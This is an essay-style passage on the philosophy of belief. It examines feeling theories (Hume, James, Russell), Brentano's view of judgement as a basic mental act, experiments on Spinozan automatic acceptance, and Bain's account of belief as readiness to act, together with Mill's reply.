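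Jacovides raises the worry that the revised theory is trivial. On this theory, a belief is an idea with a special vivacity, and all anyone can say about this vivacity is that ideas with it are believed. One possible reply is that the theory still commits Hume to disputable claims, for instance that every belief involves a feeling. It is also part of a larger theory about how belief spreads from what we perceive to what we expect. The larger theory explains a lot, but Jacovides points out that it would explain just as much whatever belief turned out to be, so it can't support Hume's view of what belief is.

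Hume held that the feeling of belief is a way in which the idea itself feels, not a separate impression that accompanies it. When he remembered a journey, he believed in each incident but found no extra impression attached to each. The only exception he allowed was the relief of settling a question after long doubt. Jacovides finds most of this unconvincing, because if we find no distinct feeling in each belief when we introspect, that counts equally against Hume's own view. It is hard to say what anyone could notice that would distinguish an idea with a special feel from an idea with a feeling attached. Evidence that the feeling can occur without the idea would settle the question, and William James thought there was such evidence.

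### James and the emotion of conviction

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James called belief a feeling "more allied to the emotions than anything else". He found its closest parallel in consent. In both, a restless mind settles because one idea fills it and shuts out competing ideas, and action tends to follow. He therefore took the opposite of belief to be doubt, in which the mind is still unsettled, rather than disbelief, which is as settled as belief.

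He described cases in which this feeling is abnormally strong or weak. Drunkenness deepens the sense that things are real and true, and nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, takes this to an extreme. Under its influence, James wrote, a man's soul "will sweat with conviction" while he is unable to say what he is convinced of. At the other extreme are people with a "questioning mania", who can't settle on any conception and ask why a glass is a glass or why men are not as big as houses. Some melancholic patients also complain that nothing seems real any more. In a report by the psychiatrist Wilhelm Griesinger, which James quotes, such patients say that they see and hear, but that things don't reach them, as if there were a wall between them and the world.

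The nitrous oxide case suggests that something like conviction can occur without any content, which Hume's view does not allow. But a man who is convinced of nothing in particular does not believe anything, so the feeling alone is not belief. It may also not be the same feeling that people have when they are convinced that a train has left. The man under gas might be feeling a general sense of importance and calling it conviction because that is the nearest word.

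The melancholic patients are better evidence against the theory than for it. James wrote that they believe in nothing as they used to. Yet a patient who tells a doctor about the wall presumably believes that the doctor is there and that things looked different last year. She says it is "as if" there were a wall, which suggests she doesn't believe there is one. She seems to have lost a sense of closeness to things but kept most of her beliefs about what exists. The man who asks why a glass is a glass probably still drinks from it, which suggests he still believes it is a glass.

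Healthy people can also lose the feeling but keep the belief. Price describes a traveller who flies home and finds it hard to believe he was in Rome only yesterday, though he clearly remembers being there.

James quoted Mill's note and thought it mostly correct about what belief feels like. Belief, he said, "feels like itself". He also asked under what conditions people believe things. He thought a newborn mind that contained only the image of a candle would believe in the candle, because nothing else could contradict the image. A man can dream of a winged horse without difficulty, but if he adds that the horse is his old mare Maggie in her stall, the wings conflict with what he knows about her, and he gives them up. When ideas conflict, James thought, we tend to believe the ones that hold our attention, rouse our feelings or move us to act.

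Russell pointed out a consequence that James did not draw. If we believe whatever nothing contradicts, the idea alone is enough, and belief does not need a special feeling. Doubt, rather than belief, would then need explaining.

In *Belief as emotion*, McCormick (2025) argues that believing is a type of emotion in which a person feels that her representation of the world is accurate. McCormick takes emotions to be inseparable blends of thought and feeling, so this view differs from the one that belief is an idea with a sensation attached. It also does little to analyse belief, because feeling that one's representation is accurate sounds very much like believing it. McGrath (2025), replying in a paper also called *Belief as emotion*, doubts that the view is plausible and disputes McCormick's claim that the usual account, on which beliefs respond to evidence, cannot deal with delusions, political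 opinions and trust.

### Russell's three feelings

Russell developed the feeling theory in more detail in lectures published in 1921. He agreed with Mill that, as far as anyone can discover, the images in memory do not differ in themselves from those in imagination. A man who remembers his breakfast has images of it together with a feeling he might express as "this happened". Without that feeling, he would only be imagining a breakfast.

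Russell thought there were at least three such feelings: memory, expectation and bare assent. Suppose someone has images of falling rain, of wetness and of the patter of drops. Depending on which feeling accompanies these images, she remembers that it was raining, expects rain, or simply assents to there being rain. In memory and expectation, Russell put the past or future in the feeling rather than the content. But a person who believes that Caesar landed in Britain in 55 BC has only bare assent, and the date is part of what he assents to.

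The memory that it rained may be true while the expectation that it will rain is false. The two therefore have different contents, so remembering rain and expecting it do not differ only in how the person feels about the same thing. Bare assent is more useful for Mill's question because its content can stay fixed.

Russell also saw that a thought and a feeling of assent might occur together without the person assenting to that thought. Someone can remember one thing and merely consider another at once, and something must tie the feeling of memory to the first. He therefore added a third ingredient, a relation between the feeling and the content. But he described this relation only by saying that the content is what the person assents to, which uses the notion he was trying to explain, much as James Mill's appeal to the self had done.

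Russell thought that the man under nitrous oxide has the feeling of belief without its being related to anything believed. He speculated that people in this state look for something to attach their conviction to, and that many mystical revelations come about in this way.

He differed from Mill and James on whether the analysis could go further. He said he could not analyse the three feelings himself, but he did not rule out that someone else could, and he expected assent to turn out to be a complex sensation. He was therefore treating Mill's result about belief as a report on the state of psychology at the time.

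Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, argues that belief cannot be analysed as a feeling. If the feeling is a sensation, as Russell thought, it has causes, but nobody can have *reasons* for it. A dark sky is a good reason to believe that it will rain, but nothing could be a good reason for having an itch. If the feeling is one of being convinced or sure that something is so, it responds to reasons, but we can explain such feelings only by mentioning belief.

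A defender of the feeling theory can accept the second half of this and deny that it matters. People know what pain is like without being able to define it, and perhaps they know conviction in the same way. Smithies (2023) holds roughly this view in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*. The view is consistent, but defending the feeling theory this way means agreeing with Mill that belief cannot be defined in other terms.

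### Feeling sure of something one rejects

If belief is a feeling of conviction, anyone who feels convinced of something believes it. Suppose the woman on the train feels sure that she left her door unlocked. But she remembers trying the handle, and she photographed the bolt because she often has this feeling. She looks at the photograph, concludes that the door is locked and stays on the train, although the feeling continues all the way to work.

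Hacker would say she has a felt inclination to believe the door is unlocked but does not give in to it. This seems the natural description, because she says the door is locked, plans her day accordingly and would be astonished to find it open.

Smithies holds that feeling convinced is enough for belief, whatever effects the feeling has. On his view, beliefs are states that we can criticise as irrational when they conflict with the evidence, with each other or with the person's actions. A deluded man's conviction may have hardly any of the usual effects of belief, but we still want to call him irrational, and Smithies thinks we can do so only if the conviction is a belief. By the same reasoning, the woman on the train irrationally believes that her door is unlocked. If she also feels some conviction about her conclusion from the photograph, she believes that the door is locked as well.

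People do sometimes have contradictory beliefs, so this is not absurd. But the theory does not explain well which belief is her considered view. If strength of feeling decided this, her considered view would be the belief she rejects. If her conclusion came with no feeling at all, the theory would imply that she does not believe it, even though she stays on the train because of it.

We can also criticise her without supposing that she believes the door is unlocked. If she kept checking the photograph, we might call that unreasonable because she already knows the answer. James described a milder version of this conflict, in which a physicist is persuaded that warmth is really the motion of molecules, but as soon as his attention lapses, the world of felt warmth and colour becomes his "absolute reality" again. It would be strange to conclude that he changes his opinion about physics each time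 this happens.

A defender could reply, perhaps rightly, that the woman has anxiety that only resembles conviction. But if the two feel alike to her, they differ in that she does not rely on the anxious thought when she reasons and acts, and the defender cannot appeal to that difference if the theory mentions only feelings.

### Beliefs that nobody is feeling

Someone who finds plaid ties hideous still finds them hideous when he is asleep, and beliefs persist in the same way. Price, in the lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, gives the example of his long-held belief that Rome was founded in 753 BC. If believing were having a feeling, he would have lost this belief whenever he thought about something else, and everyone would lose nearly all their beliefs on falling asleep.

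The usual reply, which Russell gave explicitly, is that the theory is about present judgements. When we speak as if we always believed that Charles I was executed, he wrote, we mean only that we are ready to believe it when the subject comes up. On this view, the feeling makes the present judgement a belief, and a stored belief is a disposition to have the feeling. Price thinks that anyone who treats belief as an occurrence has to say something like this, and it does account for Harry, since the familiar conviction returns whenever he considers plaid ties.

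But almost everything a person believes at any moment is stored, so with this reply the theory explains nearly all beliefs by dispositions and only a few by a feeling. Price's belief about Rome also disposed him to write the date in an examination, to draw conclusions from it and to be surprised if a historian denied it. A defender of the theory has to explain why the disposition to have a certain feeling is the belief, while these other dispositions are only its effects.

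Someone can also be disposed to feel convinced of something without yet believing it. A credulous man would feel convinced of almost any rumour as soon as he heard it, but he does not believe rumours he has not yet heard. To exclude such cases, the defender must say that the conviction has to come from something the man already takes to be true, and this brings back the notion of belief.

Smithies prefers to say that feeling convinced and being disposed to feel convinced are two ways of believing. He argues that they belong together because the same standards of rationality apply to both. For example, Harry's opinion of ties can be inconsistent with his other opinions whether or not he is thinking about it. But the disposition can exist for years without the feeling, so the feeling is not what the two have in common.

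Some unfelt beliefs are active rather than stored. Russell described a person who drinks tea from a glass, thinking it is beer, and another who steps onto what looks like a tiled floor but is soft carpet. He took their shock to show that each had been expecting something else. He counted such expectations as beliefs, although people don't normally notice them. Because these beliefs guide what the drinker and the walker are doing at the time, Russell could not treat them as mere readiness to believe. He would have to say that the drinker had an unnoticed feeling of expecting beer, and the only evidence for that feeling is the drinker's surprise.

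## Belief as a basic kind of mental act

Franz Brentano argued in *Psychologie vom empirischen Standpunkte* (*Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, 1874) that believing is a distinct way of having an object in mind, whereas Hume and Russell both looked for something that colours or accompanies an idea when a person believes it. Brentano quoted the conclusion of Mill's note on belief with approval and wrote that Mill had come nearer than any other philosopher to a correct view.

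### Presenting and judging

Brentano sorted all mental acts into three basic classes. Someone who pictures a centaur or understands a question has a presentation, which means only that something is before her mind. If she also accepts the thing as real or rejects it, she makes a judgement. If she likes it, wants it or shrinks from it, her act belongs to the class Brentano called love and hate. He counted seeing a window and remembering a journey as judgements, as well as considered verdicts, because the person takes the window and the journey to be real. Judgement in this sense is close to what Mill called belief, but it also includes disbelief.

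Brentano compared judging with wanting. A person must think of an ice cream to want it, but wanting it is more than thinking of it. Likewise, a person must think of a thing to accept or deny it, but accepting or denying it is a new relation to it. The object is then in the person's consciousness twice, once as presented and once as accepted or denied.

Brentano believed that people can notice this if they attend to their own judgements. But he admitted that his opponents appealed to inner experience too, so he also set out to show that every other account of the difference fails.

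### What the difference cannot be

Judging that some tree is green differs from merely thinking of a green tree. Brentano reasoned that the difference must lie in the causes or effects of the thought, in its content, in its intensity, or in the way the person relates to the object.

Bain held that a belief is a thought that guides action. Brentano replied, as Mill had, that if one thought guides action and another does not, the two must already differ in themselves.

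Brentano made a similar objection to James Mill and to the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who also traced belief to inseparable association. John Stuart Mill had looked for cases of belief and association where one occurs without the other, but Brentano was willing to suppose that they always occur together. He pointed out that a habit of thinking of two things together is a disposition, not a thought, and shows only in the thoughts it produces. Suppose a man has seen so many stones fall that the idea of dropping one always brings the idea of its falling. If he thinks of the falling stone just as he did before he had the habit, his thought has not become a belief. If the habit has changed how he thinks of it, his belief consists in that change, and the association is only the cause.

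This argument is better than Mill's in one respect, because James Mill could not answer it by disputing what astronomers or frightened men believe. But it assumes that believing occurs in a present thought. Someone who thinks that Harry still believes, while asleep, that plaid ties are hideous may accept that a belief *is* a disposition.

Many philosophers had held that a judgement differs from a mere presentation in its content, because a judgement combines ideas, such as *tree* and *green*, and a mere presentation does not. Brentano answered with an example. A person who knows little about plants and has forgotten about autumn leaves is asked whether any tree is red. He has no opinion, but he understands the question, so he must be thinking of a tree as red. He has combined the two ideas in the same way as someone who judges that a tree is green, but without judging anything. A person who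 had seen only red-leaved trees and was asked about green ones could even have in mind the same content as Brentano's own judgement that a tree is green.

Mill had made the same point in his *Logic*. We can put together the ideas of gold and a mountain without believing in a golden mountain. And a man who denies that Muhammad was an apostle of God has to combine the same ideas as a man who affirms it.

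Brentano dealt quickly with the view that belief is a matter of intensity, because he expected few people to defend it. He mentioned the familiar cases of vivid images that we do not believe and faint ones that we do. He also argued that if accepting a thing were thinking of it strongly, denial would be hard to explain. Denying a thing can't be thinking of it weakly, since a man may firmly deny that there are ghosts while he pictures one in detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* (2000), he also doubted, in a later edition, that presentations and judgements belong on a single scale of intensity. Confidence is not vividness, so making a mere thought more vivid would not turn it into a hesitant opinion.

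Brentano concluded that judging must be a different way of relating to the object.

### The analogy with love and hate

He supported this conclusion by comparing judgement with emotion. Two presentations are opposed only if their objects are, as hot is opposed to cold, but love and hate can be opposed when they have the same object, and so can acceptance and denial. Feelings vary in strength, regardless of how vivid their objects are, and judgements vary in certainty. Love and hate can be morally good or bad, and judgements can be knowledge or error, while mere presentations are none of these. People also come to love one thing for the sake of another, as they infer one judgement from another. Since emotion is a basic class, he argued, judgement must be one too.

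Any analysis of belief should account for these facts, but they are weaker evidence that belief cannot be analysed. Supposing, for instance, also comes in opposed forms, since the woman on the train can suppose that her door is locked or that it is not, without believing either. Alexius Meinong, one of Brentano's students, included such assumptions alongside judgements in his own classification.

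Dewalque (2018), in *Natural Classes in Brentano's Psychology*, explains that Brentano cared so much about classifying mental acts because he thought most psychological laws apply to only one kind of act, so psychologists must separate the kinds before they can discover the laws. Brentano compared psychologists with physicists, who could not have got far in studying heat, light and sound without first telling the three apart.

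The comparison gives a good reason to keep belief and mere thought separate, but separating them doesn't show that belief is basic. Physicists eventually explained sound as pressure waves and heat as the motion of particles, yet it had not been a mistake to treat sound and heat as distinct subjects with their own laws. Judgement could likewise be a natural class and still consist of something else.

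### Why judging does not add "exists"

Brentano rejected the natural objection that a believer differs from someone who only wonders about red trees by joining the idea of existence to the idea of a red tree. He argued that anyone who accepts a whole accepts its parts, so someone who accepts that there is a learned man thereby accepts that there is a man. If judging that God exists meant accepting a combination of God and existence, it would likewise include accepting God. But someone who accepts God has already judged that God exists, so the idea of existence adds nothing to the judgement.

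Denial is different, because a combination can fail to exist even when its parts exist. A person who denies that there are learned birds does not deny that there are birds. If "there are no centaurs" denied only a combination of centaurs and existence, it would not deny centaurs themselves, which is absurd.

Brentano also appealed to perception. To hear a tone is to take it as real, and he thought the hearer obviously does this without applying a concept to it. He also thought we get the concept of existence by reflecting on our own judgements, so nobody could have used that concept in making her first judgement.

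The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Brentano's Theory of Judgement* point out that the argument about parts assumes we can accept an object by itself. One could object that we can accept an object only together with something else, in which case the idea of existence may add something after all.

But Brentano has a simpler argument that avoids this difficulty, because it works whether or not existence is a genuine predicate. The man with no opinion about red trees can wonder whether a red tree *exists*. He then has the idea of existence in mind without judging that one does, like the woman who imagines that she *really* locked her door.

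Philosophers often describe belief as accepting something as true. Brentano used the phrase himself, but he warned that the believer does not apply the label "true" to anything. A woman who sees a tree accepts the tree. If someone asks her whether she is right to accept it, she may judge that she is, but that is a further judgement about the first one.

Brentano went further and claimed that every judgement accepts or rejects an object. "All men are mortal" becomes "there is no immortal man", and "some tree is green" becomes "there is a green tree". Mill had given "a centaur is a fiction of the poets" as a statement that doesn't require centaurs to exist. Brentano wrote to him about this view and answered that the statement does require a poets' fiction to exist. Mill replied in February 1873 that he had seen at once that such statements could be converted into statements of existence, but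 he continued to regard "exists" as a predicate. Brentano hoped to settle the matter on a visit to Mill in Avignon that summer, but Mill died before he could go.

### An added element or a different mode

Mill and Brentano both thought that belief could not be reduced to ideas, but they described belief differently. Mill wrote of an *element* in remembering that is not a difference between the ideas. Brentano restated Mill's view as the claim that presenting and judging are two fundamentally different ways of being conscious of an object, which philosophers often call modes.

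Calling belief an element suggests that it is an ingredient, and something would then have to attach it to one idea rather than to another that the person has at the same time. Russell ran into this problem with his feeling of assent. Brentano's restatement avoids it by treating belief as an act of accepting, because accepting always means accepting something, just as pointing always means pointing somewhere.

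In *Brentano on Judgment*, Kriegel defends this part of the theory and explains it in modern terms. A person who judges that there are zebras affirms their existence without ascribing existence to them. The affirmation is part of how she represents zebras, not part of what she represents. Kriegel compares this with the ordinary phrase "believing *in*" something. When Jimmy believes in Santa Claus, what he represents is just Santa Claus, and the commitment to Santa Claus being real comes from the act of believing.

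Brentano had to treat two modes as basic, whereas Mill needed only one basic element. If Jimmy's sister disbelieves in Santa Claus, Brentano says that she has the same object in mind as Jimmy and rejects it. Most philosophers now follow Gottlob Frege and Adolf Reinach, who argued that she accepts something else, namely that there is no Santa Claus. James similarly thought that we disbelieve a thing only because we believe something that contradicts it.

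However, the terms "element" and "mode" explain little about what belief is. Saying that the woman who remembers locking her door relates to it in a special way does not yet explain why she stays on the train, or why a neighbour's call would surprise her.

### How much "irreducible" establishes

Brentano argues by elimination, so his argument depends on considering every possibility, and its weak point is his treatment of causes and effects. He was right that if a belief guides action and a mere thought does not, something must explain the difference, but it need not be a special way of being conscious of the object. Similarly, a wine glass breaks easily because of how its molecules are arranged, so we don't need to treat its fragility as basic. Pottery and ice are also fragile, for somewhat different reasons.

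Belief might similarly be explained by how the brain stores a thought or which other processes can use it. Such a fact would concern the thought itself, as Brentano required, though the thinker could never notice it. Brentano had reason to leave this possibility out, since he argued elsewhere in the book that no mental activity is unconscious. If we are conscious of everything about a mental act, a difference we cannot consciously break down has no hidden parts. Few psychologists would now accept that assumption, and without it the argument shows only that belief is not a difference in content or vividness. Brentano seems to have become less sure of this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later argued that Bain's view was compatible with his own.

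James had set the limit of analysis more carefully. He called Brentano's chapter "admirable" and agreed that in any proposition we must distinguish the subject, the predicate and the relation between them from the attitude we take to the whole. He also agreed that "nothing more can be said" about this attitude through internal analysis. But he said that one can study a mental state by asking either what it consists in or what produces it and what it is connected with. He accepted Mill's verdict only as a description of what belief is like for the believer, and spent the rest of his chapter on the causes of belief.

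James thereby accepted that belief is introspectively simple but left open whether it is fundamental. Mill's and Brentano's arguments can support only the claim about introspection. Studying the causes of belief can still reveal facts that introspection misses.

### Present-day defenders

Brentano's theory of judgement never became popular. According to Dewalque, almost all his students except Anton Marty gave up the threefold classification, and Brentano himself sometimes favoured putting presentation and judgement in a single class. Kriegel says that the theory gained little ground outside the centres of Brentano's school in Vienna, Prague and Innsbruck. He thinks that philosophers in the English-speaking tradition resisted it mainly because it does without propositions, which they usually use to describe what people believe and how they reason. A logician who followed Brentano would have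 to rewrite even the inference from "if the window is open, the room gets cold" and "the window is open" to "the room gets cold".

Although the theory is generally unpopular, philosophers now routinely distinguish a belief's content from the attitude, and would agree with Brentano that someone who wonders whether there are red trees can share his content with someone who believes there are. They disagree with him about whether the attitude can be explained further. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists explain the attitude by its functional role, which Brentano regarded as a result of the attitude.

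Ralph Wedgwood and Nick Zangwill argue instead that the basic fact about belief is a norm, a standard that the believer can meet or fail to meet. Wedgwood holds that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and that being subject to this standard is part of what it is to be a belief. Zangwill thinks that mental attitudes differ in what they rationally require of a person. If the woman on the train believes that the door is locked and that the cleaner has no key, she ought to conclude that the cleaner cannot get in, but she has no such obligation if she is only imagining these things.

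This explains why the believer is mistaken when the door is open but the daydreamer is not, which Mill and Brentano did not account for. It also applies to beliefs that nobody is thinking about.

But the truth standard also applies to guesses. If a quiz contestant has no idea which river is longest and guesses the Nile, the guess is correct if and only if the Nile is longest, though the contestant may not believe that it is. Zangwill's requirements better distinguish belief from guessing, because a mere guess does not oblige the contestant to draw conclusions from it. One can still ask why the requirements apply to one state and not another. The obvious answer is that the first state is a belief, but this answer uses belief to explain the requirements. Zangwill could reply that it is the nature of belief to have these requirements, and that this needs no further explanation. He would then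 have said more about belief than Mill did, but would leave unanalysed the notion of what a person ought to think.

### The candle and the winged horse

Mill, Brentano and most of their critics assume that a person can think of a thing without taking any view of it, and that belief is something more. The seventeenth-century philosopher Benedict de Spinoza rejected this. In a passage that James quotes, Spinoza describes a boy who imagines a horse and notices nothing else. The boy has no reason to doubt that the horse is there and could not doubt it if he tried. Spinoza argues that imagining a winged horse is simply affirming that the horse has wings. In his view, people withhold belief only when they have another idea that conflicts with the first.

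James made the same point with his imagined newborn, whose whole world is a hallucinated candle. He concluded that any object that nothing contradicts "is *ipso facto* believed".

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier agreement, in the same chapter, with Brentano's view that belief presupposes the mere thought. The two claims are consistent if the thought comes first only in the sense that one can't believe a thing without thinking of it, much as one can't run without moving. But then a mere thought need not exist on its own before a belief does, whereas Brentano thought that it often does. He held that in the simplest mental acts the object is only presented, although the person always knows that she is having the presentation.

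Brentano's example of a man who is asked whether any trees are red seems to be a counterexample to Spinoza, because the man doesn't believe in red trees even though nothing he knows rules them out. James answers that the question brings two contradictory possibilities to mind, that some tree is red and that none is, and the contradiction keeps the man from believing either.

Daydreams are harder for James to explain. A woman may picture a stranger in a green coat beside a canal without giving the scene a place or a date. The scene conflicts with nothing she knows, yet she doesn't believe in it. James would say that the stranger is real in a world of his own, as he thought a dreamed horse and its wings are real in the place where the dreamer sees them. He counted many such worlds, including those of science, Greek myth and *King Lear*. But in this sense Mill also believed in Falstaff, and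 he would still want to know how that differs from believing in Lafayette.

In James's account, a conflict begins only when someone says that the candle exists in the outer world even when nobody sees it, or that the horse is old Maggie in her stall. Claims like these are what Mill meant by belief. The newborn makes no such claim and perhaps could not. James showed that the newborn would not doubt the candle, but a mind that can't yet tell real things from unreal ones might neither doubt a thing nor believe in it.

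### Experiments on automatic acceptance

In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues drew a prediction from Spinoza's view. If people believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and need an extra step to reject it, then interrupting them should leave them believing false claims but not make them doubt true ones. If accepting and rejecting take the same effort, an interruption should disrupt both.

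In their best-known experiment, participants learned what they took to be facts about the Hopi language, such as that a "monishna" is a star. After each statement, a word on the screen indicated whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and participants had to press a button at once. When the experimenters later asked which statements were true, the interruptions had made people more likely to misremember false statements as true, but not true statements as false.

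In 1993 Gilbert and colleagues tested whether such claims also affect people's decisions. Participants read a fictional police report in which some details were labelled as false, and then recommended a prison sentence. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, a later defence of the Spinozan view, reports that readers occupied by a second task recommended shorter sentences when the false details excused the criminal and longer ones when they made the crime worse. On this interpretation, the readers reasoned from the false details as people reason from their beliefs, rather than merely storing them.

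The result is striking, but it has another possible explanation. A busy reader may understand a detail without believing it, miss or forget the label, and later take the detail to be true because most of what police reports contain is true. He would then believe it by the time he chooses a sentence, but the Spinozan claim is that he believed it as soon as he read it, and neither experiment directly measured belief at that moment.

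Later experiments make the alternative more plausible. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov noticed that the Hopi statements give very little information when they are false. Someone who learns that a monishna is not a star has no idea what it is, whereas someone who learns that "this man is alive" is false knows that he is dead. Interrupting people made them forget that a statement was false only if it was uninformative when false.

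They also tried to test people closer to the moment of understanding. Participants read a statement and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. If the statement implied the word, participants answered faster when they knew the statement was true than when they knew it was false or didn't know either way. On the Spinozan view, people who don't know whether a statement is true should treat it as true, but these participants didn't.

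Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but more often mistook true ones for false when they were implausible. This pattern would be expected if people who cannot remember the label guess from what sounds likely. The original statements could not have revealed the difference, because nobody would guess from its content that a statement like "a monishna is a star" is false.

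In 2013, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder published a test of the related idea that people mark only false claims in memory and treat all unmarked claims as true. Their participants read trivia statements from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Those who knew beforehand which source was which remembered which statements were false as well as which were true, even a week later. This counts against the idea about memory, though people could perhaps still believe a claim for an instant before labelling it true or false in memory.

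The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends the strongest version of the view. In *Thinking is Believing* (2014), he argues that people cannot withhold assent from any proposition they consider, because merely having the thought triggers belief as a reflex. Spinoza and James allowed other ideas to prevent belief from the start. James could therefore explain the results on implausible statements by saying that people never believed them, because they conflicted with what people already knew. Mandelbaum has to say that people believed the statements and then rejected them. Since he also thinks that rejecting a belief takes effort, on his view interruptions should have left the belief in place.

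His view also implies that people have a great many contradictory beliefs. On his view, a mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime, in order to prove that there isn't, briefly believes that there is. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe a theory on which the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, so that changing one need not affect another that conflicts with it, and this would make the contradictions possible. But the mathematician goes on reasoning from the supposition after he has rejected it, and he then has the claim in mind without believing it.

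The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that distracted people often end up believing false claims they would otherwise have rejected, particularly when the claims sound plausible. It does not establish Mandelbaum's conclusion that understanding a claim always involves believing it.

### If the Spinozan view were right

Mill would have to give up the claim that someone who merely imagines an event does not believe in it. Each time he pictured Falstaff in the tavern, he would have briefly believed that Falstaff was there. His father would also have been at least partly right about people who deny ghosts but fear them in the dark.

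Mill looked for an element that memory has and imagination lacks. If belief comes with every thought, the added element is in imagination instead, because a person who imagines something must also reject the thought or keep it apart from the rest of what they believe. Psychologists should then study how people do this. Brentano would have to stop treating acceptance and rejection as equally basic, because a person could reject only what they had first accepted.

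This would not support James Mill's own theory. In his son John Stuart Mill's example, an astronomer no longer believes that the sun sinks but finds it as hard as ever to stop picturing it that way. Belief would also be no easier to define. Gilbert and his colleagues had to judge whether distracted readers believed the false details in a police report by looking at what the readers did with those details.

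## Belief as readiness to act

Gilbert and his colleagues tested whether distracted readers believed the false details in a police report by looking at the prison sentences those readers recommended. Alexander Bain would have gone further and said that believing the details consists in effects like these. He wrote in *The Emotions and the Will* (first published in 1859) that belief "has no meaning, except in reference to our actions".

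### The pool and the sweet shop

Bain thought that belief is involved only when we do one thing as a means to another. An animal with water already at its lips drinks because drinking relieves its thirst, and Bain saw no need to mention belief in explaining this. But an animal that sees a pool in the distance runs to it as eagerly as it would drink, even though running does nothing for its thirst. Something other than relief must keep it running, and Bain called this belief.

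Bain used the link between belief and action to measure how strongly someone believes. If a person pursues a means with all the energy she would give to the end, she fully believes that the means leads to the end. If she pursues it half-heartedly, her belief is weaker. Bain also judged the strength of belief by how people feel once they have the means. A thirsty man with a glass of water in his hand has almost stopped suffering before he drinks. If one man's promise pleases us nearly as much as his keeping it would, and another man's promise hardly pleases us at all, we trust the first man more.

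Like John Stuart Mill, Bain denied that an inseparable association is enough for belief. He pointed out that people brought up on the New Testament cannot hear of "Diana of the Ephesians" without thinking of the word "great", but they do not believe in her greatness.

Bain's own measure of belief has trouble accounting for differences in energy. In his note to the 1869 *Analysis*, he admitted that a vigorous man will walk fast even if he is unsure of reaching his destination, while a feeble man will dawdle however good his evidence is. Bain said that energy makes belief seem "greater or less than it really is". But in the same note he identified belief with the active disposition itself, and if that is right, it is hard to see what the belief "really is" apart from the energy. He needed a way to distinguish the walker's confidence from his energy.

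### A confidence that experience cuts back

James Mill thought that belief grows with repeated experience, whereas Bain thought that it starts at full strength and that experience mostly reduces it. An animal born on a summer morning and able to walk at once would behave as though daylight would never end, until a few nights corrected the mistake. Bain compared this tendency to Newton's first law of motion, by which a moving body keeps moving until something stops it. A hungry animal that has found food once along a road sets off down it again with complete confidence, and five successes do not make it five times as confident. Adults keep some of this credulity. For example, they assume that other people's minds are like their own until they have been wrong often enough to stop.

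This is an attractive account of why people generalise so rashly. It is less clear that the newborn animal believes the light will last. The animal makes no preparations for darkness, but neither would one that had no expectations about light. Bain called the newborn's state "tantamount to" full belief, but if only actions count, he could not distinguish it from having no expectations.

Bain tried to explain memory in the same way. A man who has just had a drink now has only an idea of his thirst, and Bain asked why he takes it for something that really happened. He answered that the mind makes no sharp break between the present and the moment before, so the man goes on treating the thirst as real unless something checks him. But the drink was such a check, since the man no longer acts like someone who is thirsty. He now believes that he *was* thirsty, which calls for no action. Bain also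 relied on the links between one remembered event and the next, and these explain more of the man's belief.

### Mill's reply

Mill accepted that we believe what we are ready to act on, and he suggested how an idea could move someone to act. A person looking over a precipice may feel an impulse to jump, and people are said to have committed crimes they abhorred because their horror kept the idea of the crime constantly in their minds. Mill reasoned that if an idea can overpower the will, it is no surprise that an idea can also guide it.

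These examples are awkward for Bain, though Mill did not use them against him. The man at the precipice does not believe he will jump, but the idea still pulls at him. The philosopher David Velleman has argued more generally that imagining moves people to act, as in children's games of pretend. Bain could answer that belief moves people by leading them to take means to their ends, and that the idea of jumping does not move the man in this way.

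Mill objected that Bain had distinguished two thoughts by what follows them without saying how the thoughts themselves differ. "But when the consequents differ, the antecedents cannot be the same," Mill wrote. Suppose the woman who remembers locking her door stays on the train, while another woman, who only imagines having locked hers, gets off to check. Something about them must have differed before the second woman got off. Mill thought the theory of inseparable association was at least an attempt to explain that difference, which is why he spent much longer on it than on Bain's theory.

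Russell reasoned in much the same way in his 1921 lectures. If you ask a man to suppose that an escaped tiger is coming down the street, he stays calm, but if you tell him that one is coming, he may not. He may have the same images both times. Russell concluded that believing a thing and merely considering it must differ in more than content. He was more careful than Mill about where the difference lies. The believer might have something extra, or the person who merely considers the tiger might have something extra that holds back a natural tendency to run.

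### Glass and plastic

Mill's principle is hard to deny. If a drinking glass and a steel cup fall on the floor and only the glass shatters, they must have differed beforehand. The atoms of the glass form a rigid network, so a crack that starts at a tiny scratch runs straight through, whereas steel bends.

Now suppose that a plastic cup falls and cracks too. Its long, tangled molecules are too stiff at room temperature to slide past one another. The plastic cup and the glass are both fragile, but for different reasons. If fragility were a rigid network of atoms like the one in the glass, the plastic cup would not be fragile. Both cups would break if somebody dropped them, and this is all we mean by calling them fragile.

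Dispositionalists think that belief is like fragility. They can agree with Mill that the woman on the train is ready to rely on the door's being locked because of something inside her, and that a woman who merely imagines that the door is locked lacks it. Philosophers call this the basis of the disposition. But dispositionalists say that the belief is the readiness, and that its basis could vary from one believer to another, as it does between the cups. Mill said that there must be an underlying difference and then looked for belief in that difference, a step that needs an argument he did not give.

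The two women could have the same train of ideas but act differently because those ideas are connected differently with the rest of their minds. A thought is only part of what makes someone act, so a difference in action shows only that the whole causes differ. Similarly, a lit match may burn out harmlessly in one room, while an identical match causes an explosion in a room full of gas.

Mill could say that human brains are much alike, so human believers probably share a basis, just as glasses from one factory do. That may well be true, and the basis would be worth finding. But finding it would explain the readiness to act by something else, which does not fit the view that belief is "ultimate and primordial".

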